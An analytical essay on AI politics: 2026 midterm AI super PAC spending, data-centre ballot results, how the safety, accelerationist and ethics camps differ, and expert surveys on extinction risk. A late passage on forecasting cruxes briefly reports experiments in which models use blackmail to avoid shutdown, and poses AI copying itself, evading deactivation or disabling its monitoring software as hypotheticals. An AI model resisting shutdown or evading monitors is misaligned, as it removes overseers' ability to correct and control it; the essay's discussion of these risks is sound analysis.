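The Tech Right behaved much like a bloc throughout, but its opponents agreed on little besides their opposition. That was enough to defeat preemption, as it would be in a hypothetical legislature of 100 members where 40 want preemption with no new federal rules and 60 oppose it. Of those 60, 25 want rules on catastrophic risk, 20 want rules on discrimination, and 15 want to protect children. They can defeat preemption without agreeing on a replacement. But they need 51 votes to pass a law of their own, and no two of the three groups have that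 many, so all three would have to accept the same text.

The 40 have an easier task, because adding a child protection clause to their bill may win over the 15 and give them 55 votes for preemption. Blackburn's short-lived compromise with Cruz was this kind of deal. A coalition can win a vote by a huge margin and still be easy to split if its members have different reasons for their votes.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

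Three groups of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, the industry network financed mainly by Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, wants a single federal law in place of state rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given much more to a related nonprofit, but Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The populist super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

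Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites total spending of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage's figure, from another tracker, is $72.3 million. In Gage's total, the safety and populist groups, which advocate regulation, outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Neither total includes the post-election reports due on 3 December.

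The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Safety and populist groups spent $21.3 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, though Sledge gives $21.3 million as the total for the two main networks on both sides. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39.

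Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is less clearly a victory for the industry than it looks. Michael Bloomberg, his former employer, gave about $10 million to a super PAC supporting him, without stating any reason related to AI. Bores's supporters outspent the industry by about 2.6 to 1, but the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1 if Bloomberg's money is added to the industry's. The race shows that a candidate can lose despite heavy spending by supporters, but it is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

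After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing safe candidates lets a lobby reward friendly politicians and build an impressive record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

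Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races, backed the Republican in each, and lost all three. The largest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the filings Gage used. Its candidate, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

It helps to separate the candidates by party before reading this as a verdict on AI policy. The table covers 13 general election candidates who, according to Gage, have the support of one of the two main networks.

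| Winners among candidates backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates. Predicting that every candidate backed by Public First would win and every candidate backed by Leading the Future would lose would have been right for eight. The list leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats, so it isn't representative, but it suggests that party mattered much more than AI money in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed the winning Democrat and the safety network backed the losing Republican.

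A national swing against Republicans could also explain most of the populists' results. Gage credits their two groups with defeating all 11 of their targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

AI may have contributed to that swing. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters who care a great deal about data centres might have chosen the same party anyway. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI.

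### Data centres on the ballot

This problem affects the local votes on data centres less because the measures had no party label. On the same day, voters in ten states sided against the industry in 40 of 41 measures. Almost 20 of these were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Places where opponents were already organised were probably more likely to hold a vote, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally. Still, 40 out of 41 is hard to explain if most of these communities were evenly divided.

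People can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. A resident may worry mainly about electricity bills, water or noise. An AI Populist sees the vote as a way to pressure AI companies, and a MAGA Populist may want to defend the town against Silicon Valley. Someone who agrees with MIRI would welcome anything that slows the growth of computing power. If the developer promised to pay everyone's electricity bills, the resident might change sides, but the other three would have little reason to.

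## Which dimensions separate the camps

Each pair of camps agrees on something important that the third rejects. The table compares their usual positions and shows where a camp is divided.

| Issue | AI safety | Accelerationist | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | High enough to come first. Divided over whether disaster is nearly certain (MIRI) or a real but avoidable danger (Amodei) | Very low, because AI will remain a tool. Some early e/acc members would accept machines replacing people | Loss of control is negligible for the foreseeable future |
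| Timelines | Short | Short | Long, or impossible to judge because companies keep redefining the goal |
| Open weights | Limits on the most capable models | Against limits, though companies with closed models care less | No settled position, since the argument from power points both ways |
| Regulation | Binding rules. Divided between licensing or testing and a worldwide ban | Against new rules, and for federal preemption of state laws | Binding rules for AI already in use, plus antitrust. Divided between reforming AI and refusing it |
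| Competition with China | Mostly for export controls. Divided over whether it matters who wins | Beat China by moving fast. Divided over selling it chips | The race is an excuse for subsidies and weak rules. No settled position on export controls |
| Present harms | Traditionally a lower priority, less so since 2023 | Exaggerated, or solvable with more technology | First priority |

Some of these cells cover a wide range of positions. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* puts Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton at the mild end of those who want early regulation. They want governments to be ready to license the most advanced AI development, and to make companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Licensing is arguably closer to the audits that ethics researchers want than to the worldwide ban that MIRI wants.

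The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) points out that slowing AI down requires countries to act together, while beating China requires speed, and calls it weird that many leading figures want to believe in both. Amodei's plan to use a lead over China for safety research combines the two goals, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

### Two against one

Three questions are enough to put each camp in a minority of one.

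| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI transform the world soon? | Safety, accelerationist | Ethics |
| Should binding laws restrain developers? | Safety, ethics | Accelerationist |
| Could people lose control of AI? | Safety | Accelerationist, ethics |

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* illustrates the pattern with the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. LeCun thought the dangers were technical problems that people would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI would be capable enough to threaten anyone's existence in the near term and worried more about disinformation and lost jobs. The post finds both arguments strong but can't reconcile them. It expects that LeCun and Mitchell would be on opposite sides of a debate about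 whether governments were regulating too much or too little.

The alliance for regulation is weaker than it looks in the table, because safety and ethics advocates can agree that companies need binding rules and still disagree about nearly every rule. The post's author predicted in a comment that people who fear extinction would reject the European Union's draft AI Act because it dealt with the wrong risks. That would leave only the ethics side supporting it.

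The camps can also support the same rule for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends this approach to researchers with near-term and long-term concerns. It draws on the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do without having to agree on why, as countries did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Support for a bill therefore reveals little about a person's reasons.

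### Why one line isn't enough

*The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) calls the choice between accelerationists and doomers false, though people often picture the debate as a line from "pro-AI" to "anti-AI". A person can believe that AI will bring enormous gains and that the United States must lead, and still want to hold back models that would help hackers attack hospitals.

A more general objection is possible with the three camps. Suppose a camp scores +1 on a question if it mostly answers yes, −1 if it mostly answers no, and 0 if it is divided or has no settled view.

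| | Transformative AI soon | Binding regulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accelerationist | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ethics | −1 | +1 | −1 |

No single dimension can explain all three splits. If one did, one camp would be in the middle, and its score on each question would lie between the other two camps' scores or equal one of them. No camp fits that description, because the safety camp scores highest of the three on loss of control, accelerationists score lowest on regulation, and the ethics camp scores lowest on transformative AI.

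LeCun and Mitchell rejected the same claim for different reasons, and describing those reasons takes two dimensions, how capable AI will be and whether people can control it. A single line therefore can't explain their shared rejection the way it can explain why socialists and libertarians, at opposite ends, sometimes both vote against a moderate healthcare bill.

### Two dimensions fit any three camps

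Three camps always fit on a map with two axes, whether each is scored on six issues or six hundred, because any three points lie on a plane. Such a map therefore doesn't show that the debate has only two dimensions. Similarly, any two points lie on a line, so anyone who studies only near-term and long-term researchers can describe the two groups with one axis, whatever they disagree about.

The scores above fit this formula exactly:

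loss of control = transformative AI soon + regulation − 1

For the safety camp, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For accelerationists, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for the ethics camp, −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. There is no theory behind the formula. Whatever the camps had scored on loss of control, some formula of this kind would have fitted. Support for limits on open weights, where the camps score +1, −1 and 0, has one too:

limits on open weights = regulation + (transformative AI soon − 1) / 2

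A fairer test is to apply the same formulas to groups that weren't used to derive them. The AI Populists, whom Qureshi (2026) describes as seeing AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power, score +1 on regulation. They score 0 on the other two questions because their politics doesn't depend on either. The formula correctly predicts 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for loss of control, but this is weak evidence for it, because a group without a settled view is easy to place near the middle.

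Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, are harder to classify. They expect the transformation to take decades, think familiar methods can keep AI under control, and oppose restricting who may have powerful models, so they score −1 on those three issues. Their score on regulation is debatable. Tech Policy Press' *The age of AI anxiety and the hope of democratic resistance* associates their outlook with bias audits in hiring, stronger consumer protection and antitrust enforcement, which suggests +1, but their opposition to restrictions on models could lower it to 0.

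| Normal-technology scholars | Loss of control | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if regulation is +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Predicted, if regulation is 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Their own position | −1 | −1 |

Each choice is right on one issue and off by a point on the other, which is a large error on a scale from −1 to +1. This is probably because "regulation" combines the question of how people may use AI with the question of who may have it. Narayanan and Kapoor want rules about use but not about access. The two questions can look like one among the three camps because the camp that opposes both kinds of rule is also the loudest opponent of regulation in general.

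Some combinations of views are also missing from the debate. A person who expects little from AI and wants no new rules would have a predicted score of −3 on loss of control, which is off the scale. Such people exist, but a commenter under the forum post suggested that those who think AI is neither close to human level nor very risky take less part because the subject matters less to them. A map of people who argue about AI will therefore leave many of them out.

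These scores are rough judgments about group averages, so they can show that a map fails but not how many dimensions the debate has. To find that out, researchers would need to ask the same questions of several hundred people, including many outside the camps. They could then draw a map from half the answers and test how well it predicts the rest.

### What the published maps can show

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the camps by closely reading one text for each: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They examined what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives to science and technology, and whether it presents AI's course as something people can change.

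Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the clearest difference was over who should act. MIRI relies on governments working together, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR on the communities that technology has harmed. Their paper also concludes that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as largely fixed unless people follow its advice. This is an odd use of the word, since a doctor who warns that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. The paper's claim that only DAIR makes refusing to build a central principle is also doubtful, since MIRI wants the whole world to refuse to build superintelligence.

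Close reading can reveal a text's assumptions but not how many people share them, and the findings depend heavily on which text is chosen. An essay by Amodei would have made the safety camp look much friendlier to AI companies. DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research, so it gives an incomplete picture of the ethics camp's policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose their groups in advance by how each assesses risk, so their study can't establish whether risk is what separates the camps.

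Bristow and colleagues, who reject the binary of ethics against safety, list nine questions on which people disagree. These include whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether open models will pose a significant risk. The answers may correlate with the ethics–safety divide, but many people combine them in ways that fit neither stereotype. The divide doesn't match political identity either, since people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

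Such counterexamples refute the idea that everyone belongs to one of two camps, but they don't show how common mixed positions are. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all their evidence. The nine questions may also reflect fewer than nine dimensions. For example, if people who call AI companies antidemocratic nearly always consider open models safe, a single dimension could account for both answers.

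*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, sorts people largely by the language they use. "Doomsayers" talk about safety, "reformers" about ethics or integrity, and "warriors" about national security and economic competition. The first two groups resemble the safety and ethics camps, but the warriors only partly match the accelerationists. They include the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to speed AI up, and also Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who were asking for regulation against criminals and terrorists.

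Vocabulary is useful evidence of how someone wants an audience to see AI, but it is a less reliable guide to their beliefs, because the same person can talk about security to a senator and extinction to a scientist. Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which would make him a doomsayer. Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers and describe the other two factions much less sympathetically.

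A survey can only find dimensions that its questions cover. The five disagreements in Cosmos Institute's guide are whether language models can be conscious, whether to regulate before harm occurs, whether greater capability brings better values, whether language models can generate new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers. None is mainly about who owns AI, so a survey based on them could easily miss the ethics camp's central concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used statements mostly about danger and control to identify its "tool" and "agent" clusters.

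### Power, control and the threshold for acting

Expectations about AI's power explain why the ethics camp differs from the other two on timelines, but not why the safety and accelerationist camps disagree about control, since both expect powerful AI. Many in the ethics camp agree with accelerationists about control because they doubt that such AI is coming, which makes the question much less pressing for them.

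People who agree about the danger can also disagree about how much evidence they need before acting. Stix and Maas suggest that near-term and long-term researchers are divided partly by how much scientific uncertainty they tolerate. Cosmos Institute describes two people outside the three camps, Dean Ball, who drafted Trump's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who accept that AI carries real risks but oppose early rules. They argue that nobody can predict AI's course and that bad regulations are hard to undo. The safety camp applies the same reasoning to catastrophes, which are even harder to undo than bad regulations.

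### Moral priorities

Bristow and colleagues think the safety and ethics camps also have different values. They describe the safety camp as mainly utilitarian, meaning it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones. The ethics camp gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference, two people who agree on the chance of extinction could still disagree about whether a foundation should fund research on superintelligence or legal help for people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused.

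Some evidence suggests that values matter less to the dispute about extinction itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Several AI models broke the guests' arguments into premises and labelled each one as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two clashed.

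On existential risk, 82 per cent of these pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent on employment and 26 per cent on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mostly from forecasts and claims about causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, although both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today.

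Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, cited evidence that companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered, a question more data wouldn't settle.

The study divides guests into optimists and pessimists, so it would group an accelerationist and an ethics researcher together on extinction. It may also underestimate the role of values, because speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people who dismiss extinction risk simply care less about extinction. Moral priorities are more likely to explain how much attention each camp gives to present harms.

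### Trust

Accelerationists trust markets more than regulators, and the ethics camp distrusts the companies that dominate those markets. This difference explains their disagreement over regulation well, but the three camps can't all be placed on a general scale of trust. Accelerationists distrust government but want the federal government to override state laws. Ethics researchers fear what police will do with AI but need government to enforce rules against companies. People in the safety camp disagree about whether to trust even Anthropic.

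Different kinds of distrust can also lead to the same policy. Axios reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI surveillance. One of his aims is to close legal loopholes that let brokers collect Americans' data through corporations. Libertarians may worry mainly that the government buys the data, while progressives may worry mainly that companies sell it.

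A narrower question does separate accelerationists from the other two camps: whether companies will restrain themselves without being forced to. But this is so close to asking whether companies need regulation that it hardly explains why the camps disagree about regulation.

### Can people choose where AI goes?

The debate divides differently over whether people can change the course of technology. MIRI thinks governments could stop the development of superintelligence, and those in the ethics camp who favour refusal think societies can decide not to build harmful systems. Amodei calls a halt infeasible, and Andreessen thinks the knowledge has already spread too widely to contain. On this question, MIRI is closer to some of its critics in the ethics camp than to Amodei, who is closer to Andreessen.

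It therefore does little to tell the camps apart, but it is useful for understanding their internal disputes, such as the safety camp's disagreement over whether to help a careful company build superintelligence first.

Expectations about AI's power are probably the dimension most open to change, because progress in AI keeps producing new evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders now warns about the dangers of AI, and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes him as standing apart from much of the left. If the ethics camp came to expect transformative AI soon but kept its other positions, its scores would become +1, +1 and −1, and the three camps would fit on a single line. The safety camp, which fears loss of control and wants binding rules, would be at one end, and accelerationists, who reject both, would be at the other. The ethics camp would be in the middle because it wants binding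 rules but doesn't fear loss of control.

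## The dispute over how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether it can be controlled

Much of the disagreement between the camps is over three separate questions: how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether people will be able to control it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes some experts who expect whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate the world, and others who expect superintelligence to escape control and probably cause human extinction. Both groups expect extremely powerful AI within years and disagree mainly about control. A third, more mixed group expects AI to replace people in many jobs without overturning the economy or the international order.

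### Five per cent or three per cent?

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to give opposite answers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for the organisation AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in summer 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk.

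Both results could be true of the same people. Suppose 100 researchers each put a 10 per cent chance on extinction and an 80 per cent chance on serious harm from misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction would be 10 per cent, but they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. Other answers in the AI Impacts survey fit this explanation. When respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

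The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the team at University College London (UCL) sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists 3.4 per cent for existential risk, 4.0 for alignment and control, 2.0 for advanced AI, 1.6 for general safety and 1.0 for disempowerment. Together these could reach 12 per cent, more than the largest single category, malicious use (10.6 per cent). But nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned bad or careless use of some kind. The survey is therefore good evidence that more researchers worry most about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", because someone can expect superintelligence and still worry most about what its owners will do with it.

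Small changes of wording matter too. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to separate random groups.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. The timeline forecasts were even less consistent. Respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is made up of tasks.

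*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares uncertainty about AI risk to rolling a die you have only partly seen. One side has a star, two are blank and the other three are hidden. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, one in six is a reasonable answer, but as many as four of the six sides could have one. Most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance of this kind, and a single probability doesn't show how much a person doesn't know.

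Some researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey as a whole. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, declined to take part. He thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and in some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that it left out FAccT and another conference on AI ethics, where researchers who focus on present harms are likely to publish. Critics also noted that effective altruist organisations had funded AI Impacts.

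In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people inflated the result by taking part in greater numbers, but not to the objection about the wording, which would affect everyone. Grace accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that it's unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

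Grace also criticises the UCL survey for its response rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, but they count everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, which supports Grace's figure. They criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities, which they say treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

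### Tools and agents

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find the beliefs behind these estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 per cent replied. The 111 participants also included doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

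Participants rated their agreement with nine statements. Field correlated the answers to each pair of statements and linked two beliefs in a network only if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. One cluster contained the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other contained the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

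These are clusters of beliefs, so they don't show that researchers fall into two separate groups. The same pattern would appear if researchers were spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent". The links can also be weak. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The network includes only the statements that correlated most strongly, so it makes the two worldviews look tidier than they are.

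About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 per cent agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that the warnings about it are exaggerated, so the 78 per cent figure is weak evidence of agreement with the safety camp.

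### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, though it is a central idea in the safety camp's argument. (The paper's summary mistakenly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) Participants who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats the idea that exposure to this research partly explains why experts disagree.

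The correlation was only −0.23 and could have other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and they were far less likely than other participants to call the risks overstated. If their familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, this small group would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among the rest.

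An experiment in the same survey tested the idea more directly. Participants read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, then rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which isn't enough to learn a field.

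*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger effect at Harvard, where Nate Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, answered objections from Greg Kestin and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 attendees who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

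This shows that newcomers are easier to persuade, at least when they have chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, but not that ignorance had made them sceptical. Before the talk, people who knew little gave estimates similar to those of people who knew a lot. In the AI Impacts survey, too, researchers who had thought little about the subject had the same median as everyone else. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction. Unfamiliarity probably explains some individuals' scepticism but not most of the disagreement.

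### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" experts discuss AI risk at length, which should have brought the two sides closer if the sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited the concerned experts through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls with an opponent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

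| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate didn't cause all of this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

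The groups agreed about how powerful AI would become. The median sceptic put a 90 per cent chance on AI surpassing people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. But the concerned expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned gave more weight.

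The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so permanent rule by AI over a comfortable human population wouldn't count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

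### The cruxes they named

Participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a laboratory. The concerned participants gave this a 25 per cent chance and the sceptics 1 per cent. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 per cent. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

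Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who saw a 20 per cent chance of raising their estimate of the risk to 1 per cent would already have to put it at 0.2 per cent or more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of making that change.

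Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming, and whether an AI would influence an election without being told to. For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds.

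These questions run until 2030, and the METR crux is still open. The Hugging Face incident didn't show that AI agents could copy themselves, obtain resources and survive an attempt to switch them off. Experiments in which models use blackmail to avoid shutdown are more relevant to another question on the list, about whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in different domains. The sceptics gave that only a 14 per cent chance. Yet the typical participant in each group said in advance that the answer wouldn't affect their forecast. One participant thought such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate", and another said the result would depend on who was judging.

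### Did rapid progress change minds?

The sceptics put a 20 per cent chance on AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned put it at 10 per cent. AI has since done this, at least in the ordinary sense of the words, by solving some of the most famous open problems in the subject. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey had expected even slower progress, with 27 years passing before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list.

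The sceptics had also said they would put the risk at a median of 0.12 per cent if AI solved such mathematics problems and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20 per cent if AI solved them and 23.75 per cent if it didn't, so success in mathematics would, if anything, make that group slightly less worried.

This can be a reasonable response. Suppose someone puts a 20 per cent chance on advanced AI being uncontrollable, and thinks AI is equally likely to prove a famous theorem whether it is controllable or not. The proof should leave the 20 per cent unchanged. Now suppose a model disables the software that monitors it. If the same person thought this had a 60 per cent chance of happening in a world where advanced AI is uncontrollable and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, the estimate should become

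(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

or 60 per cent. The second event is evidence about control, while the first is mainly evidence about capability.

After ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers seem to have treated how soon powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause extinction as separate questions. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. The median estimates of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 and 10 per cent on the two questions asked in both years.

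But capability does affect the overall risk, because losing control of an AI can be catastrophic only if the AI is powerful. The figures below are invented, but they show how the same progress could affect people in different camps who don't change their minds about control.

| | Chance of superhuman AI soon | Chance of losing control if it comes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics researcher | 10% → 90% | 5% | 0.5% → 4.5% |
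| Accelerationist | 90% → 99% | 1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| Safety advocate | 90% → 99% | 80% | 72% → 79% |

Rapid progress should therefore change the ethics camp's views most, since the other two camps already expected it. There is little public evidence that it has, and Bernie Sanders remains an exception on the left. Members of the ethics camp can also accept the progress without changing their policies, since their argument about power doesn't depend on AI being weak.

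David Sacks, an accelerationist, was still dismissing fears of AI in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who already considered loss of control a real danger, changed his mind in 2026 about whether companies should slow down. Statements by individual public figures can't show how a whole camp has moved, but repeated surveys could if researchers sorted the answers by camp.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts on average gave a 23 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. They gave 28 per cent to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The question offered only three scenarios and no way to reject them all, and one reader disputed the summary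 of the results. Still, the survey shows that experts took both possibilities seriously in late 2025. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the rapid scenario better, though proofs are easier to check than cancer treatments, which require clinical trials.

### What would settle it

The dispute about power is the easiest to settle, because people can see what AI does. Some sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project expected many tasks to still need people, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. If robots could soon do such work, and companies trusted AI to run long projects without supervision, it would be hard to argue that AI's abilities are narrow. If progress stalled outside software and mathematics, those who expect a slow transformation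 would have a stronger case.

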